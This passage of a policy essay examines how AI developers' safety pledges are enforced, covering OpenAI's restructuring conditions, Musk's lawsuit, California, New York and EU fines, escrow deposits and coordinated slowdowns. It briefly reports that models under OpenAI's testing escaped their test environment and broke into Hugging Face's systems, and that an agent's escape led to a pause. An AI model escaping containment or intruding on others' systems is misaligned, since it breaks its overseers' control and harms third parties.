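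The conditions also protect the mission's wording, although OpenAI had already shortened its usual summary of the mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the removal of "safely" to the restructuring. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates the removal to 2024, before any agreement with the attorneys general. The memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, a separate document.

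Critics disagreed about how much the officials had achieved. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that the coalition cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, as a precedent. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, took a milder view. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan.

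Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

### The first year under the conditions

The best evidence against Weissman's view is Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He also said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. Outsiders don't know when these delays happened, how long they lasted or what they cost, so they can't tell whether the committee would prevail when a delay was very expensive.

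Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a review of every condition. The campaign found that OpenAI was meeting most of the formal requirements, or presumed so because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three conditions that depend more on judgment: considering only the mission in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors.

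Much of the concern about safety decisions arose from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI responded that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

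The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The committee has the authority to stop a release but may depend on the company to tell it when to do so.

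Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director who served solely on the nonprofit's board. Two directors who joined in July sat on both boards, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum because the other nine directors still serve on both boards.

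OpenAI had to appoint someone, but it could have chosen a person less worried about its work. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

A careless company would expect more trouble from such a director than a careful one would, so the appointment is some evidence of care. That evidence is limited because the appointment followed the outcry over Hugging Face, when OpenAI badly needed to regain trust. Two directors out of 11 also can't outvote the rest. Christiano said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and advised outsiders to judge every developer by behavior they can verify.

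The *Report Card* also lists business ties that could affect directors' judgment. About two months after the agreement, for example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Such ties matter because the memorandum lets the company's own board decide which outside interests compromise a director's independence. Owning the shares does not show that anyone put their own financial interests first.

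OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race, according to The Decoder (2026). In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the company called the Foundation "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever". That is true of its wealth, but critics complain that it lacks the staff and independence it needs to supervise the company.

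### Musk's suit over the founding promises

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024 to enforce its original commitments. He argued that he had donated about $38 million on the binding conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He claimed that the donations therefore created a charitable trust, which Altman and Brockman broke by building a business. OpenAI replied that the donations were unconditional.

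In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her ruling that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up". Fortune (2025) reported that she also indicated the balance of fairness would favor Musk if there was one. In January 2026 she let the claim go to trial, finding the evidence unclear and holding that Musk could sue even though the donations had passed through an intermediary. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* that Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial began.

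After a three-week trial, the jury unanimously found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late, and did not decide whether the promises were binding. It deliberated for less than two hours. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge saw substantial evidence for the finding and suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

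The time limit for suing was three years, so Musk needed a breach that came to light after August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that the donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least apparent, only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment from Microsoft supposedly removed the profit caps. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) sets out both timelines. Altman still described the company as capped-profit in May 2025, so OpenAI's own statements don't support Musk's date for the end of the caps.

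Schelling recommended dividing a promise into small parts so that cheating would be noticed early. But gradual change can also help a company escape a promise. OpenAI moved away from its original form over several years, in steps that were each arguably consistent with its mission. A donor who sued at the first step might have had too little evidence of a breach, but waiting for the last step risked missing the deadline to sue.

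The courts have therefore not decided whether OpenAI's founding promises bound anyone. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* adds that the verdict also left open whether donors to nonprofit AI developers can challenge such a conversion. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

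Even a losing suit can help other enforcers by producing testimony. Kolter's account of the delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit both came from this trial.

### Who is left to enforce the structure

A commitment written into a company's structure holds only if someone is able and willing to enforce it. OpenAI dropped the profit cap because the investors it limited wanted it gone and the nonprofit accepted shares in its place. The nonprofit kept control because two officials who gained nothing from the deal could threaten to go to court while OpenAI was waiting for their answer.

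The attorneys general had more leverage before the restructuring than they have now. In 2025 OpenAI needed them not to object, and delay alone harmed it. If they believe today that OpenAI has broken a condition, they have to bring a case and prove it. They may get another opportunity if OpenAI sells shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner, because any change to the Class N rights would require notice.

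Their willingness is harder to judge. The memorandum opens by crediting OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to California's economy, and its first condition keeps the headquarters there. California would lose jobs and tax revenue if OpenAI left, so it has a reason to avoid a serious conflict. But Bonta's office has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the *Report Card*. Both attorneys general are elected, so an outsider relying on them also has to consider who might replace them.

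## Legal texts and proposals: what breaking a pledge costs

The conditions set by the attorneys general bind only OpenAI, but broader laws now allow fines for breaking some safety pledges. California's law has applied since January 2026. The European Union (EU) has been able to fine developers of the most capable models since August 2026, and a New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, though *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control in January.

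### A duty to follow one's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies mainly to "large frontier developers". LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these as companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people.

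Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also requires the company to comply with its framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the company includes it in the framework. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The same maximum applies to false statements about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

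The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, security and outside testing, but the company chooses the thresholds and doesn't have to promise to pause. The company can also change the framework without approval, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't specify whether the old version still applies in the meantime, so a company might try to weaken its framework, release a model and announce the change afterward.

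Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and published the new text with its reasons. Publishing these would satisfy the rule even if the pledge was part of Anthropic's legal framework. That is doubtful, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for California and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

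The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same duty and the same rule on changes, but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Legislators in California and New York both lowered the fines they had first planned. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million during drafting, according to a State Assembly analysis that also lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

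The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, regardless of any pledges they have made. They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI both signed in 2025. Signatories write a safety framework, follow it, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable by criteria they set in advance. They may revise the framework if they notify the EU's AI Office, but their duty under the Act remains.

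| | What the developer must do | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Can it rewrite its pledge first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California (SB 53)** | Publish a framework and comply with it | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| **New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027)** | Publish a framework and comply with it | Attorney General | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Yes, on the same terms |
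| **EU (AI Act)** | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but it must still reduce the risks |

### What the fines could deter

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion (Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion), or roughly $185 million a day. At that rate, it takes in enough to cover California's maximum fine in eight minutes and New York's higher one in 23 minutes. The EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days of revenue, or about $2 billion if revenue stayed at that level for a year.

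Suppose keeping a pledge would delay a model by six weeks and cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue during that time, or about $780 million. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, but customers who left for a rival might stay away for longer than six weeks, so the figure is only a rough estimate of the incentive to break the pledge. The table applies the bond condition to each fine.

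| Fine | Largest temptation it offsets if the developer is certain to pay | With an even chance | With a one-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 million** | $1 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| **$3 million** | $3 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| **$2 billion** | $2 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |

A single state fine is hundreds of times too small to deter Anthropic from breaking a pledge. The EU fine would be large enough if Anthropic expected about a 40 percent chance of paying the maximum, though regulators seldom impose the maximum for a first offense. If a pause cost Anthropic $96.5 billion, a tenth of its June valuation, even the EU fine would equal only about 2 percent of what the company would save by breaking its pledge to pause.

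The EU also bases its maximum fine on the previous year's revenue. If a developer's revenue has grown tenfold since then, the most it can owe is 0.3 percent of its current yearly revenue, or about one day's worth. The maximum fine is therefore smallest, relative to current revenue, for the fastest-growing developers, which may have the most to gain from a breach.

### Orders, repeat violations and lost standing

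A developer could owe more than one fine. Neither state law defines what counts as a single violation, so a court might count each unsafe release, each false statement or each day separately. Even so, it would take about 780 maximum fines in California to offset the temptation in the example.

The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which can cost the developer more than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, three months without sales there would cost it $3.4 billion, more than the maximum fine in the example.

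Whistleblowers in California can also sue, but only over their own treatment. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) explains that they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees. Whistleblowers matter more for detecting violations. A developer may not punish employees who report serious dangers or violations of SB 53 to the Attorney General, and a large developer must also let them report anonymously inside the company. If these protections raised the chance of exposure from one in ten to one in two, the same fine would deter a violation even if the developer stood to gain five times as much from it.

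The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, lists lost goodwill among users as a further risk of violations. A court ruling could increase that loss considerably, because companies often escape blame by disputing whether they broke a promise. If a court fined a developer $1 million, that would settle the dispute, and customers or recruits might react far more strongly than the size of the fine would suggest.

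### Statements that mislead customers or investors

Penalties under older laws against deception can be larger. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can act against a company whose claims mislead customers about something that matters to them. It often begins with an order, and the company pays penalties if it violates it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A developer that advertised safety tests it hadn't carried out could face a similar order, and penalties if it violated it.

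States have similar laws. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued under California's to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

Securities law protects people who buy shares because of a false statement about something important. If the statement is in the registration documents for a public share sale, buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November sale. Suppose its documents contained a false safety claim, and the shares fell 10 percent below the sale price when the truth came out. The buyers could claim up to about $8.1 billion, four times the EU fine in the example.

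A case against Boeing shows that these claims can also reach individuals. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Boeing of misleading investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Boeing paid $200 million to settle, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million, almost three years after losing the job. Such liability gives leaders a personal reason to be truthful, even if they expect to leave before anyone finds out.

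But these laws punish deception, and a broken promise isn't always deceptive. A company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind has misled people only if it keeps advertising the promise. Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts, on the grounds that no reasonable buyer relies on them. Investors must also have lost money to have a claim, so they would have none if dropping a safety pledge raised the share price, however much the decision endangered everyone else.

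### Why companies may promise less

A precise promise is easier to enforce than a vague one, so a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to be vague. Suppose a promise to wait 90 days after a failed safety test would bring a developer trust worth 10, while a promise to "act responsibly" would bring 8. If the precise promise exposed the developer to an average of 3 in legal costs, including the cost of mistaken claims, it would be worth only 7, and even a developer that intended to wait would choose the vague promise.

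SB 53 creates the same incentive because the fine depends on what the developer has written. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". It would be almost impossible for an outsider to prove in court that the company had stopped believing this. The wording may reflect honest uncertainty about what would justify stopping, but a cautious lawyer would also prefer this kind of promise.

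Outsiders don't necessarily lose out when developers make fewer pledges. If breaking a precise pledge has serious consequences, the developers that still make one are more likely to expect to keep it. A legislature can also set minimum requirements that apply whether or not a developer makes a pledge, as the EU has done, so that a developer gains less by not making one.

Liability for harm has the same advantage, because victims of an accident can sue whether or not the company promised them anything. But they can sue only after the accident, and if the damage is large enough, the company won't be able to pay for it. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability when they fail to take reasonable care. He also wants federal law to leave states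 mostly free to set stricter rules.

### A deposit in escrow

A deposit avoids that problem, and a 1977 federal law already requires something similar of American coal companies. Before they dig, they must post a bond large enough for the regulator to restore the land if they don't. Whoever takes over the mine has to replace the bond, so the guarantee survives a change of owner. The law also lets regulators accept some large companies' own promises to pay. Several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with such promises outstanding, which is a good reason to insist on real assets.

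None of the three AI laws requires a deposit, but a developer could offer one. A deposit would suit Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, because a breach would happen on a specific date and someone inside the company could observe it. Anthropic has also promised to host outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls these evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators could report a breach to an arbitrator, and an independent institution could hold the deposit under instructions that Anthropic cannot change.

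The deposit would have to be about $1.6 billion to offset a $780 million gain from breaking the pledge, if a breach had an even chance of forfeiting it. Anthropic could easily afford that, since Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October. At an assumed 5 percent a year, tying up the money would cost about $80 million annually. Offsetting a $96.5 billion gain would take a deposit of $193 billion, which is more than Anthropic had. Escrow therefore looks practical for short delays but not for a pause that could make Anthropic lose its place in the market.

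New leaders could not take the money back, but they might send the evaluators away and then break the pledge unobserved. The agreement would therefore need to treat the evaluators' loss of access as a breach in itself.

### Slowing down together

Developers have shown more interest in slowing down together than in posting deposits. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Anthropic had also urged AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

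Amodei adopted the letter's phrase in September and proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would admit the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's stock-market filing that, apart from admitting the evaluators, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

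The 14-day wait and the six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November go a little further than that, but they may not reduce Anthropic's lead by much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate their effects. It estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Observing the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to impose would postpone it by about two months. These are medians of very wide ranges.

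On the same day, November 30, OpenAI published its own position, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It does not propose a first limit, anyone to check compliance or any consequence for a developer that ignores the rules.

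OpenAI also points out that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It paused after an AI agent had escaped from a test environment, and even a careless developer might have stopped then to find out what had gone wrong. So the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop when nothing had yet gone wrong and a rival was gaining on it.

Both companies could make their statements binding by signing a contract that takes effect once every rival named in it has signed. If pausing together cut each developer's loss in the same proportion as in the earlier example, the deposit needed from each would fall from about $1.6 billion to $600 million. The first signatures would be weak evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless one could sign without risk if it expected another to refuse. The last signer could not rely on a refusal,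 since its signature would bring the contract into force, so that signature would be much stronger evidence.

Amodei's proposed law would instead let the government block a company from training or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A blocked developer has nothing to gain from breaking its pledge, so the penalty would not have to grow with the company's revenue. Lifland supports the idea but expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

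| | What would trigger the penalty | Who would hold or impose it | Size | After a change of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deposit in escrow** | A dated event that evaluators can observe | An independent institution | About $1.6 billion in the example | Stays in place |
| **Contract among rivals** | A breach after every named rival has signed | An institution the signatories choose | About $600 million each in the example | Stays in place |
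| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | Using a new model in research too early | Nobody | Reputation only | New leaders can end it |
| **OpenAI's proposed limits** | Passing a limit that developers have yet to agree on | Nobody so far | Not specified | New leaders can drop the proposal |
| **Amodei's proposed law** | A model that poses an unacceptable risk | The government | Loss of permission to train or release the model | Lasts until legislators change it |

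A contract among rivals also has to specify which rivals must sign. If it covers only American companies, pressure from Chinese developers will continue, but a contract that also requires Chinese developers to sign may never take effect. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Lifland proposes that developers pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and resume slowly if negotiations fail.
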